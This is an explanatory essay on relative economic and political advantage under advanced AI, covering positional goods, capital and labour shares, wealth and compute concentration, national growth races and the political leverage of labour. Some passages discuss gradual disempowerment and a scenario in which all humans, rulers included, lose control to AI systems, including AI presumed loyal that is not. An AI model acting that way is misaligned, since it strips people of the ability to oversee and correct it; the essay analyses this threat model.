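# Relative economic and political advantage when AI erodes human agency

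## What do relative advantage and loss of agency mean?

Relative advantage means having more wealth or power than other people, however much one has in absolute terms. Agency is the ability to affect outcomes such as one's own income or a government's decisions. If advanced AI comes to do most work, the people who own or command it may become much richer and more powerful than everyone else, who may lose what has so far given them influence: labour that others need, votes, and the option of refusing to cooperate.

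People who take this prospect seriously disagree about what follows from it. Some are trying to reach a top position before full automation, when AI and robots can do all work at lower cost than people, so labour no longer limits production. They fear joining a "permanent underclass" of people without capital who could never rise. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, thinks they are pursuing the wrong goal. He expects most futures to end either in annihilation or in plenty for all. Even if a few oligarchs captured the gains, he writes half in jest, their charity would leave everyone else with a terraformed moon, and the strivers would get a moon 20% bigger. Others expect no human to hold power for long, because AI systems will replace people step by step in the economy, the state and culture, a process known as gradual disempowerment.

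These camps are partly answering different questions. A person can worry about income, rank, or having any say at all, and these worries are easy to confuse.

### Being ahead and having enough

A runner preparing for a mountain marathon for teams of two, in the RSA's *Who's got the power?* (2012), hopes only to finish in one piece. Any number of teams can do that, and one team's success costs the others nothing. Finishing is an absolute advantage. Winning is a relative one, since only one pair can come first. (The runner uses the race to illustrate two kinds of power, but it fits rank better: the winners do not make anyone do anything.)

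Economic growth helps more people reach a given standard of living, but the economist Fred Hirsch argued in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) that it does much less for people who want to be better off than others. He coined the term "positional goods" to explain why. In what he called the material economy, which includes food and household machines, an hour of work yields more as technology improves. The positional economy consists of things that are scarce for physical or social reasons, or that crowding spoils. Growth does not produce more of these, so access to them depends on how a person's income compares with other people's.

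Hirsch never precisely defined "positional good", and later writers have used the term in two senses. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, concludes from Hirsch's book that he meant scarce goods in fixed or nearly fixed supply. The plainest example is a painting by an Old Master. The limit can also be social. An "undiscovered" beach stops being undiscovered when enough people find it, and a leadership job loses its appeal when ten people share it.

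The other sense concerns comparison. For the economist Robert Frank, a good is positional if its value depends heavily on how it compares with others of its kind. For the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, the value depends on how much of the good the holder has relative to other people. Their standard example is a university degree, which counts for less in the job market as more applicants have one.

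An object can be positional both because its supply is fixed and because people compare it with what others own. Drissen's example in *A Losing Game* is a house on the beach. Nobody can make more beachfront, so a buyer has to outbid other buyers, and the owner may think less of the house once her friends own bigger ones. Hirsch's son Philip gives a similar example in the University of Ferrara's *Note Biografiche*. He writes that he cannot afford the views over Sydney Harbour "even on tiptoe", alluding to his father's best-known line, "If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better."

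The difference matters for the claim that rank will stop mattering when goods are plentiful. Someone with no envy or interest in status may still want the harbour view for its own sake, and will still need more money than the other bidders to get it. Tyssedal points out that fixed supply alone is enough to start a wasteful competition. He adds that many supplies are only nearly fixed, so one person's gain need not equal another's loss. He also notes that a fixed supply matters little in practice if people can easily get a good substitute.

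With his moons, Alexander is in effect betting that people will accept substitutes, so that with enough land elsewhere, few would fight over a harbour. That bet looks weaker for political influence, because no increase in production can give everyone more say than everyone else. Brighouse and Swift count the means of influencing a democratic contest among positional goods.

### Who gets the income

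National income goes partly to people who work and partly to people who own productive assets such as land, machines and software. Economists call these parts the labour share and the capital share. If a bakery earns 100 after paying for its ingredients and the bakers take home 60, the labour share is 60% and the capital share 40%.

As capital accumulates, capital's and labor's shares of income depend on how well capital can replace people. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) explains the traditional pattern with hammers and hands. When there are more hammers than hands to use them, hammers lose value and hands gain it. This is one reason to doubt that, in the past, the rich could gain an ever larger share of the total just by saving.

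Inputs that behave like hammers and hands are gross complements: accumulating more of one lowers its share of income. They are gross substitutes in the opposite case, when accumulating more of one raises its share. (Economists put the dividing line at an "elasticity of substitution" of one.)

A small calculation shows how much it matters whether capital and labour are gross substitutes or gross complements. Suppose labour, L, stays at 1 while capital, K, grows from 1 to 100, and each input earns its marginal product, the output that one more unit of it would add. Capital and labour are gross substitutes if output is (√K + √L)², and gross complements if output is 1/(1/K + 1/L).

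| | Wage, K = 1 | Wage, K = 100 | Labour share, K = 1 | Labour share, K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross substitutes | 2 | 11 | 50% | 9% |
| Gross complements | 0.25 | 0.98 | 50% | 99% |

With gross substitutes, workers' absolute income rises more than fivefold, but their share of income collapses. With gross complements, capital owners end up with about 1% of income, even though they have a hundred times more capital. More capital can raise output without limit in the substitutes case, but output can never exceed 1 in the complements case because labour is the bottleneck.

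Labour and capital can be gross substitutes without being perfect substitutes. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* points out that each may still make the other somewhat more productive, which is why the wage in the first row rises. The same essay equates full automation with gross substitution plus the condition that even a little capital, such as the electricity to run a machine, is enough to replace a worker. The calculation above leaves technology unchanged, so its higher wage is an illustration, not a forecast.

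### Power and agency

Income does not determine who can decide what. Social theorists use "power" in two ways. Power-to is the ability to bring about an outcome, such as a tenant's ability to mend her own leaking roof. Power-over is the ability to make others act against their will, such as her landlord's ability to make her leave when she wants to stay. Thomas Hobbes gave a classic statement of power-to, and the sociologist Max Weber gave one of power-over, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005). Philosophers still dispute whether power-over is a kind of power-to or a separate concept.

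On either view, the two can grow at different rates. In *The Sources of Social Power*, the sociologist Michael Mann similarly distinguishes the power people gain by cooperating from the power some exercise over others. Cooperative power grew enormously in the twentieth century, a period that also included fascism and two world wars. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to almost 7 billion in 2010, and average lifespan doubled.

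Someone can also have power-over without using it. Philosophers speak of domination when one person can interfere with another at will, even if they never do. For example, a tenant with no lease is dominated in this sense even if the landlord is kind.

Agency concerns the same subject from the position of people with less power. Economic agency is the ability to affect one's income and the economy through work, saving, ownership or refusal to cooperate. A nurse uses it when she gets a raise by threatening to quit. Political agency is the ability to affect collective decisions through votes, protest, holding office or refusal to obey. Parents use it when they save a village school by threatening to vote out the council. The nurse and the parents succeed because the hospital needs her work and the council members need their votes. A man who lives on a generous allowance that he can neither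 negotiate nor replace may be much richer than the nurse, but he has less economic agency.

People had political agency before there were elections. In *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, the sociologist G. William Domhoff cites research suggesting that ordinary members of small prehistoric societies could discipline would-be rulers by gossip, scorn and shunning, and if necessary by killing them. People could also leave, which deprived the ruler of subjects.

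Mann traces power to four sources. Ideological power comes from the need for meaning, shared norms and ritual, and churches and political movements usually hold it. Economic power comes from the need to extract, transform, distribute and consume what nature provides. Military power, in Domhoff's summary, is organised physical violence, and political power is a state's regulation of a territory. Mann separates military from political power because many states have not controlled all the armed forces on their territory, and because generals sometimes overthrow governments. Holders of one kind of power can convert it into another, as when a rich donor buys political influence, but no single source underlies the rest.

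For most of the period that Mann's third volume covers, 1890 to 1945, all four sources of social power drew in more and more people in the advanced countries. "The masses were leaping onstage in the theater of power," Mann writes, as workers in factories, conscripts in mass armies, members of mass parties and followers of popular ideologies. Each of these roles gave ordinary people something to withhold, and they would have less to withhold if AI systems could fill the roles instead.

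### Two ways of losing agency

People could lose agency in two quite different ways, and arguments about relative advantage often go wrong by mixing them up.

**Case A: most humans lose agency and a few keep it.** Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described one version in an interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. Elections continue, and the candidate who offers the nicest material benefits wins. Voters accept this because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what everyone else hears and believes. In this scenario, most people do very well in absolute terms.

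Case A would start from an unequal world. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* estimates that almost six billion people already live in countries without free and fair elections. But people still have a good deal of agency to lose, since more than two billion live in electoral democracies and no company earns as much as 1% of world output.

**In case B, all humans lose agency to AI systems, including those at the top.** Some people could still rank above others. A child king whose regents make every decision keeps his palace and outranks all his subjects, but he governs nothing. The richest person in case B might be in a similar position, legally owning a vast fortune but having no real control over what the AI systems managing it do.

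Getting ahead is worth much more in case A, where the winners of a race for position gain real control over the future, than in case B, where they gain at best a more comfortable life than others who also have no control.

AI governance researchers usually discuss case A as power concentration, in which a few people or organisations gain so much power that the majority can no longer contest their decisions. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs, 2026) gives the most careful definition of the extreme form, a scenario in which AI enables one actor or a small group to gain enough power to "severely disempower a majority of people", in a way that becomes entrenched and that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. The power may be economic, political, military or ideological, a list close to Mann's.

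The definition has three components:

- **Acquisition.** AI has to be what gives the actor its power. This could happen through better access to models or to hardware, or through a combination of AI with older advantages, such as a government's security services. Stead and Hobbs note that Amazon, Microsoft and Google already control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.
- **Disempowerment.** The actor has to use the power to disempower most people, for instance through a coup, mass surveillance, the replacement of paid labour or control over information.
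- **Entrenchment.** The new order has to sustain itself. One mechanism is what they call human redundancy: people lose the leverage that came from their labour, their buying power, their service in armies and their cooperation with government.

This test is demanding, since a country where AI made a few people extremely rich would not meet it as long as the majority could still tax them. The second component is also open to dispute. Stead and Hobbs hold that AI-derived power does harm only when somebody exercises it, but anyone who regards domination as bad in itself would say the harm begins earlier, once a few people hold such power over most others.

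In another mechanism of entrenchment that Stead and Hobbs describe, the difference between the two cases may depend only on whether AI systems are loyal. Heads of state have always depended on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them. Stead and Hobbs suggest that a ruler could replace these people with loyal AI systems. This would remove one of the oldest checks on rulers, but only if the systems really were loyal. If they were not, the ruler would now depend on a coalition of machines, and case A would have become case B.

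## Who gains relative power from advanced AI?

In case A, a few people keep their agency while most lose it. Owners of productive assets are the obvious candidates to keep theirs, because they still have an income when nobody needs their labour. Economists have therefore focused mostly on the contest between capital and labour. There are similar contests between people with large and small fortunes, between AI companies and the firms that depend on them, and between leading countries and the rest. The forecasts in this section assume that owners control what they own, which would no longer be true in case B.

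### Capital against labour

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless heavy redistribution or a shock such as a war interrupts it. He pointed out that the rich save more of their income and earn better returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

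Trammell and Patel argue that inequality from accumulation alone corrected itself in the past, because capital and labour were gross complements, like hammers and hands. A rich family that saved more raised its own income, but it also lowered the return on everyone else's capital and pushed up wages. They compare such savers to the owners of oases in a desert. One owner who digs another oasis earns more, but if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls so far that together they earn less than before.

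There is fairly strong evidence that labour has been the scarce input in production. Owners of capital in developed countries have historically received 20 to 40% of national income, with no long upward trend until recently. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Inventors also put most of their effort into saving labour, which would be odd if labour were not scarce.

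Full automation would end the correction. If robots can build, run and repair other robots, new factories no longer need workers. Returns on capital then don't fall as people accumulate more of it, and the owners' share of income climbs towards 100%. Partial automation might do the opposite. If people still had to do some important part of the work, demand for that part would soar, and labour's share could even rise. The forecast therefore depends on machines taking over all the important tasks.

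Workers' pay does not have to fall when their share of income does. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do any human work given enough computing power, or "compute". He assumes that compute grows without limit. Some work, such as energy, logistics and science, is a bottleneck, meaning the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Other work, such as hospitality or literature, is supplementary and could stay at today's level without holding anything else back.

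In the long run machines do all the bottleneck work, although people may still do some of it alongside them. In the simplest version, where all work is a bottleneck, total output settles at

Y = A × (Q + H)

Here Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute it would take to replace every human worker, and A is the output from each unit of compute. Before AGI, more compute could make people more productive, but in this equation human work is just added to compute. A worker whose job would take five units of compute earns 5A, however large Q becomes. Labour's share of income is H divided by Q + H. If H is 100, that share is 50% when Q is also 100 and 1% when Q reaches 9,900, though wages are the same in both cases. The same limit on wages applies to supplementary work, because anyone who charged more for it than the compute would cost could expect a machine to take the job.

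Restrepo also proves that total wages cannot fall below their level before AGI. If a representative 1% of workers moved to a zone without AGI, they could produce what they used to. If they had been earning less than that outside, the economy would gain by moving them, and a perfectly competitive economy leaves no such gain unused. The proof concerns the sum of wages, so many individuals could still lose. It also fails if production needs another scarce input, such as land, because workers in the zone would have to compete for it with the AI economy. Restrepo thinks this problem is limited because AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. David Ricardo came to a gloomier view in the early nineteenth century. As Krugman explains, Ricardo realised that technology strongly biased towards capital can lower wages even while total output rises.

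The transition to this endpoint could be gradual or abrupt. If compute is scarce, firms automate each task only when it becomes worth the cost, and workers have time to move to other tasks. If compute is plentiful but the software is missing, a job can disappear as soon as a program can do it. In that case, people with a skill that machines cannot yet copy earn a large premium, then lose it suddenly.

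The endpoint does not seem close on Restrepo's own figures. He puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and all the world's computers at about 10^21, so eight billion brains would have at least 80,000 times the computers' capacity. The computing power behind AI models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). If all computing power grew at that pace, computers would match the brains' capacity in roughly nine to thirteen years. Estimates of the brain's capacity are little better than guesses, so this calculation shows only that reaching the endpoint need not take centuries.

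Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that capital's share of income will rise, perhaps to 70%, but disputes that it will approach 100%. For that to happen while workers still earn something, capital would have to grow forever. Savers will keep adding to it only if the return covers their impatience and the value their machines lose each year. Rapid progress makes last year's chips obsolete, so that loss might be 30% a year. If savers also required 3% for their impatience, the return would have to stay above 33% however much capital existed. If it fell below that, accumulation would stop and labour would keep a share.

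A return of 33% is very high by present standards, but perhaps not for machines that copy themselves. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), estimates that the stock of physical capital could double in about a year after AGI. That would be well above Albrecht's threshold until land, energy or materials ran short. The dispute also matters less for relative advantage than it might seem, because even if capital's share stopped at 70%, owners would still receive more than twice as much as all workers combined.

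Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, gave another reply in an interview that he and Trammell did with Patel. He expects a "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a human took part. For example, a doctor might leave every other task to machines and still deliver the diagnosis. In an experiment that Imas helped run, people offered much more real money for a unique art print by a human artist than for a unique print by AI. When they heard there would be 500 copies, they offered much less for the human print, while their offers for the AI print did not change. Imas concludes that buyers wanted a connection with the artist.

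Trammell wrote out the best case for this view, and then argued against it, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Suppose that a person's satisfaction is 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L), where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. She does not care much for human services. They can never give her more than one unit of satisfaction, while machine-made goods can give her ten. But suppose L stays at 1 as K grows, and prices reflect how much satisfaction one more unit would add:

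| Machine-made goods (K) | Share of spending that goes to human services |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

She ends up with so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing to her, so she pays nearly all her money to people such as singers.

Trammell doubts that real economies will follow this path. Some things other than human services would stay scarce, such as natural beaches, and people might keep wanting more of others, such as extra years of life. Human company also takes time, which becomes more valuable as the alternatives improve. He notes that arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1% of American GDP, and wages in that sector less than 0.6%. In the interview, he imagines a Mongolian of the distant past, who might have expected people in an age of abundance to buy all the horses and yurts they wanted and spend the rest of their money on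 singers. Instead, people invented many other things to buy.

The economists Imas and Trammell disagree most about how easily people feel they have enough. Imas thinks even business magnates accumulate wealth largely to win admiration, and eventually spend it. Trammell answers that a few people who never tire of accumulating capital would save the most and eventually own most of it, so their tastes would determine what the economy produces. Trammell's argument seems stronger over the long run because it holds even if there are very few such people. But Imas is right that hardly anyone has measured how much buyers would pay to keep a human involved.

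American statistics for 2026 are weak evidence for the forecast, because most of the fall in workers' share of output came too early for AI to have caused it. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that workers received 52.8% of output in the second quarter, the lowest share since records began in 1947. The share was 63.9% in early 2000. A chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that it has mostly been between 54 and 57% since 2010. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) that the surprising recent gains in productivity also predate AI. Imas cites research that finds no fall in labour's share when the accounting rules are held constant.

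Jobs data are a more direct test, and so far they show little effect. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that AI had displaced relatively few workers, though he saw signs that it was replacing labour in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced people (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026). Imas describes the same pattern among programmers in his interview with Patel. Junior jobs were still growing, but slightly below their earlier trend, while demand for senior engineers had if anything increased.

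Employers blame AI more often. The Taiwanese journalist 方 (2026), in *聯準會：AI 投資推升經濟成長 恐加劇美國財富不均*, reports that American firms announced 617,189 job cuts in the first ten months of 2026 and attributed 121,401 of them to AI, about one in five and more than twice the number for all of 2025. In October, however, firms attributed only 1,265 cuts to AI, the lowest monthly figure of the year. These announcements are weak evidence. Imas worries that firms may lay people off to show investors that they are keeping up with AI.

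So far, AI seems to replace some beginners and make experienced workers more useful, as Trammell and Patel would expect while people remain a bottleneck. This neither supports nor undermines their prediction about what happens afterwards.

### Large owners against small

If income shifts from work to ownership, it also shifts towards fewer people. Economists measure how unequally income or wealth is distributed with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. For the United States, *Capital in the 22nd Century* gives a Gini of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. For publicly traded stock it is over 0.9. The wealthiest 1% of American households own 54% of household stock holdings, and the poorer half own 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

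If everyone's wealth consisted of the same mix of assets, full automation would raise the Gini coefficient for income from 0.42 to about 0.75. Trammell and Patel expect a bigger rise, because the rich own more of the assets that automation would make productive. The poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in property, usually their own home. An ordinary house in Kansas City does not help to make chips or robots, and the very rich of the future will not want it. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini might settle at a level like 0.95, even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

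Unequal saving would widen the gap further. Suppose two people each start with $1 million and earn a 10% annual return. One reinvests 50% of her income, so her fortune grows by 5% a year. The other reinvests 90%, so his grows by 9%. The table also shows the results for a 30% return, which is possible in a fast-growing automated economy.

| Return | Reinvests 50%: fortune after 50 years | Reinvests 90%: fortune after 50 years | Ratio |
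|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $11.5 million | $74.4 million | 6.5 |
| 30% | $1.1 billion | $155 billion | 143 |

The bigger spender is never poor in this example. At the higher return she becomes a billionaire, while her relative position collapses.

Unequal returns have a similar effect. If two equally rich people each reinvest 90% of their returns, but one earns 12% a year and the other 10%, the first will be 2.3 times as rich as the second after 50 years. Large investors often earn more because finding and checking a good investment costs about the same whether they put in a thousand dollars or a billion. Piketty found that the biggest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010. Private companies, whose shares the public cannot easily buy, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and now hold 19%. Many young firms grow fastest while they are still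 private.

Old fortunes have not taken over because founders of new companies have overtaken the heirs of old ones, and heirs have wasted their inheritance. Trammell and Patel expect both to happen less. If AI systems do the work of entrepreneurs, the systems' owners will get the profits that now go to founders. Trusts that release money slowly can protect a fortune from careless heirs. In the long run, they argue, most wealth will belong to people who started out rich, saved nearly everything, took the right amount of risk and limited their heirs' control of the money. They see redistribution, mainly through a tax on capital, as almost the only way to stop this, while Albrecht thinks such a tax would mostly hurt workers.

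The argument looks weaker on returns than on saving. In the later interview with Patel, Trammell himself says that it is "already not that hard to index", meaning to buy a fund that tracks the whole stock market. Private firms still make up well under 20% of the value of American companies of any size, and he expects OpenAI and Anthropic to go public before long. AI might also make it cheaper for firms to meet the disclosure rules that keep some of them private. A small saver with an index fund could then earn about the same return as a billionaire.

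That would help only people with something to invest, and 42% of Americans owned no stock in 2022. 方 reports that Barr quoted figures in November 2026 showing that the richest tenth of American households hold nearly three-quarters of all wealth and the poorer half hold 2%. This concentration predates the AI boom, but it matters for the forecast because it determines how much wealth each group starts with.

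### AI companies against the firms that depend on them

The companies that build a new technology do not always get rich from it. Railways made more money for people who shipped goods than for those who owned the tracks. Imas points out that everyone uses both electricity and social media, but the gains from electricity went mostly to its users, while the profits from social media went to the platforms. People don't generally see power companies as a threat to democracy.

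Barr said that with enough competition, AI could become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity" that helps small businesses thrive, Reuters reports. Otherwise, he said, the gains could go to the owners of a few winning companies. He also said that competition had so far kept access to AI relatively broad, according to IANS's *US* (2026).

Open models, which anyone can download and run, are one reason to think AI will resemble electricity. Imas argues that if they stay six to nine months behind the best private models, the whole world will have AGI within months of the first company to build it. This argument holds if a few months' lead is worth little. But if the leader's AI can speed up its own improvement, or keeps learning from its users, others might be unable to close a six-month gap. Trammell adds that even a company with a large lead need not make a few people extremely rich, since the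 public could own its shares.

Free models would still need chips to run on, and ownership of chips is much more concentrated. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies would earn money from both open and private models. The largest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2% of American GDP, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026).

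The best-known AI developers own very little of this hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the following estimates of the computing power five developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Developer | Compute in use (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
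| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world total in operation at about 16 million, so the five were using a little under 40% of it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A developer that rents has to share its earnings with its suppliers, some of which, including Google, are also its competitors. SpaceX now rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google.

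Power in the AI industry is concentrated in a few companies, but different companies control different parts of it. Five own most of the chips, and a slightly different five train many of the leading models. A single manufacturer in Taiwan makes the chips that provide almost all the computing power, according to Stanford HAI. For now, this division makes it hard for any one company to control the whole industry. The concentration also means that nearly all the likely winners are already very large firms, though OpenAI and Anthropic are partial exceptions.

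### Leading countries against the rest

For about 75 years, the world's poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They had many workers who could produce much more with imported machines and methods, while rich countries could grow only by inventing something new. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up growth to slow or stop once machines can replace workers, because a poor country's labour will no longer attract investment. Incomes per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital each country started with.

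Natural resources would help a few countries. American companies are building data centres in the Gulf because of its oil. But natural resources account for only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of those in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's. Imas is somewhat more hopeful because open models might let poor countries skip a stage of development, as mobile banking did in Nigeria, where it is much more common than in Germany. He admits that economists have given the question far too little attention.

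On this view, the ranking of countries would stay fixed. Davidson's Forethought essay considers whether the leader could instead pull away, without attacking anyone, until it produced more than 99% of the world's output. If two economies both grow by 3% a year, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. But after AGI, a country could turn output into more AI workers and robots, which would in turn produce more output. Growth would then speed up, and a bigger economy would grow faster than a smaller one.

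Davidson illustrates this with the formula Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Y₀ is its output at the start, t is time and k sets the pace. With k at 0.01, two economies that start at 2 and 1 develop like this:

| Time | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 51 |

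The formula gives the larger economy infinite output at time 50, so physical limits would have to slow its growth before then. Davidson also concedes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much. In Restrepo's model, growth accelerates only if the supply of compute does.

Trade is the first difficulty for the argument. Countries that trade with each other grow as one unit, so the rest of the world could form a bloc larger than the leader. The United States produces about a quarter of world output and would need more than half to outweigh such a bloc. Davidson thinks this is possible. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable gain would put the United States at around 70%. The United States and its allies already exceed half.

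No country can make everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover how to build the Dutch machines that print advanced chips. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. But if all countries lost the same proportion, a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half. The leader might not even have to stop trading, because it could use the threat to get better terms of trade.

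Davidson is most convinced by the objection that other countries can copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century by adopting technology developed elsewhere. A country with a lead in AI would also want to sell it. American AI systems might teach German workers to build robots in German factories, and Germany would then have the robots. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop American companies from making very profitable sales. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest only through a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology at home. He thinks the most likely version is a group of democracies extending today's chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian states. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also try to do this.

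A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks secrets would be easier to keep once AI systems do all the research in a data centre, because no human would know anything worth stealing and no human spy could join the team. This is a fair point about ideas and software, but it applies less to robots and other products, which a rival can buy and take apart.

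Members of a winning bloc would also have reason to fear each other. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this might refuse to join the original 51. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country has a government to prevent such splits.

A country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming the sun's energy in space. Only about a billionth of that energy reaches the earth. If a country produced 90% of world output when large-scale use of solar energy in space became possible, it might claim 90% of that energy, and would then keep its advantage even after other countries caught up in technology. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of output could take nearly all of it.

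Davidson also asks whether a single company could outgrow the world. It would need a monopoly on the best AI, and would then have to build up more physical capital than everyone else combined before its rivals caught up. The world's productive capital is worth about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson considers this outcome unlikely, partly because a government would have strong reasons to step in.

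The United States has a large lead in the inputs to AI. In May 2025 it had about three-quarters of the world's capacity in large AI computing clusters and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI. The gap in chips may grow. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

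These numbers make it more plausible that the United States could come to produce more than half of the world's output. They provide less evidence about whether it could keep other countries from copying or sharing the technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, and so is the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes nearly all the chips.

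## Do people lose political influence when their labour is no longer needed?

People without capital could still vote to tax the people who have it. As long as they can do so, even extreme inequality need not leave the majority poor or powerless. But governments have listened to voters partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can replace people in those roles, their votes may have less influence.

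Widespread democracy is recent enough to make it reasonable to worry that people will lose political influence when their labour is no longer needed. Garfinkel's *Is democracy a fad?* (2021) points out that democratic states used to be rare and mostly small, and tended to become less democratic as they expanded or fell under the influence of larger states. A reasonable person a thousand years ago would not have predicted democracy's recent spread.

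### What rulers need from the people they rule

When train drivers strike, employers and ministers lose something every day until they settle. Taxes give people a slower kind of influence. English kings who wanted money for wars had to ask parliaments for it, and the parliaments demanded concessions in return. Military service can also strengthen a claim to be heard. In 1971 the United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18, after campaigners argued that men old enough to fight in Vietnam were old enough to vote. (Scholars still debate how much conscription contributed to democracy in general.)

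Soldiers and officials can refuse an order. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

People's political influence depends on their being hard to replace. 80,000 Hours argues that if machines did all economic and military work, people would have no valuable labour to withhold and no force to match the government's, so strikes and uprisings would stop working.

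### Why elites gave people the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to people who would use it to tax them because the elites feared revolution and had to make a promise that people would believe.

*A Theory of Political Transitions* explains why an elite facing a revolution might extend the vote instead of just offering money. The threat of revolution usually passes, and the elite then has no reason to keep paying. People who foresee this will not settle for one payment. The vote solves this problem because it lets them set taxes themselves after the threat has passed.

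As a simplified example, suppose the elite can transfer at most 10 a year to everyone else, and people value next year's money at 90% of this year's. Democracy would give them 10 every year, which is worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100 to them today. Without the vote, they get 10 now and 10 in any later year when an uprising is possible. If the chance of that in a given year is q, the elite's promise is worth 10 + 90q. Suppose also that an uprising would succeed and would be worth 60 to the rebels after the damage it caused.

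| Chance that an uprising is possible in a later year (q) | Value of transfers without the vote | Enough to prevent an uprising worth 60? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 | No |
| 50% | 55 | No |
| 90% | 91 | Yes |

In this model, the vote is most valuable to people who are powerful only occasionally. The elite has to concede the vote if an uprising is rarely possible, but transfers alone will keep the peace if one is possible nearly every year, because people know they will soon be able to threaten the elite again.

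Now suppose that armed robots can put down most uprisings, so a revolt has only a one-in-ten chance of success. Revolting is worth 6 to the rebels instead of 60, even if they face no punishment for failing. The elite could keep the peace with a single payment of 6, without giving anyone the vote. If revolt were hopeless, the elite would not have to pay anything.

Most rich countries already have universal suffrage, so their citizens would need to worry about losing it. In the model, the rich have a motive to take it away because they pay higher taxes in a democracy. In the example, abolishing democracy would save them up to 100. The costs of a coup and of governing a hostile population afterwards deter them, but both would fall if machines could replace soldiers and workers.

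The historical evidence for the model is mixed. In its favour, Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany were followed by democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. But the University of Exeter's *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* reports research finding that states could not redistribute through taxes before they extended the vote. If so, elites could hardly have offered the transfers that the model describes. They may even have avoided building a tax system for fear that it would later be used against them.

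Democracy probably had other causes too, such as rivalry within the elite and changing moral views. If so, the end of the threat of revolution would remove only part of democracy's support.

### Why a government might stop investing in people

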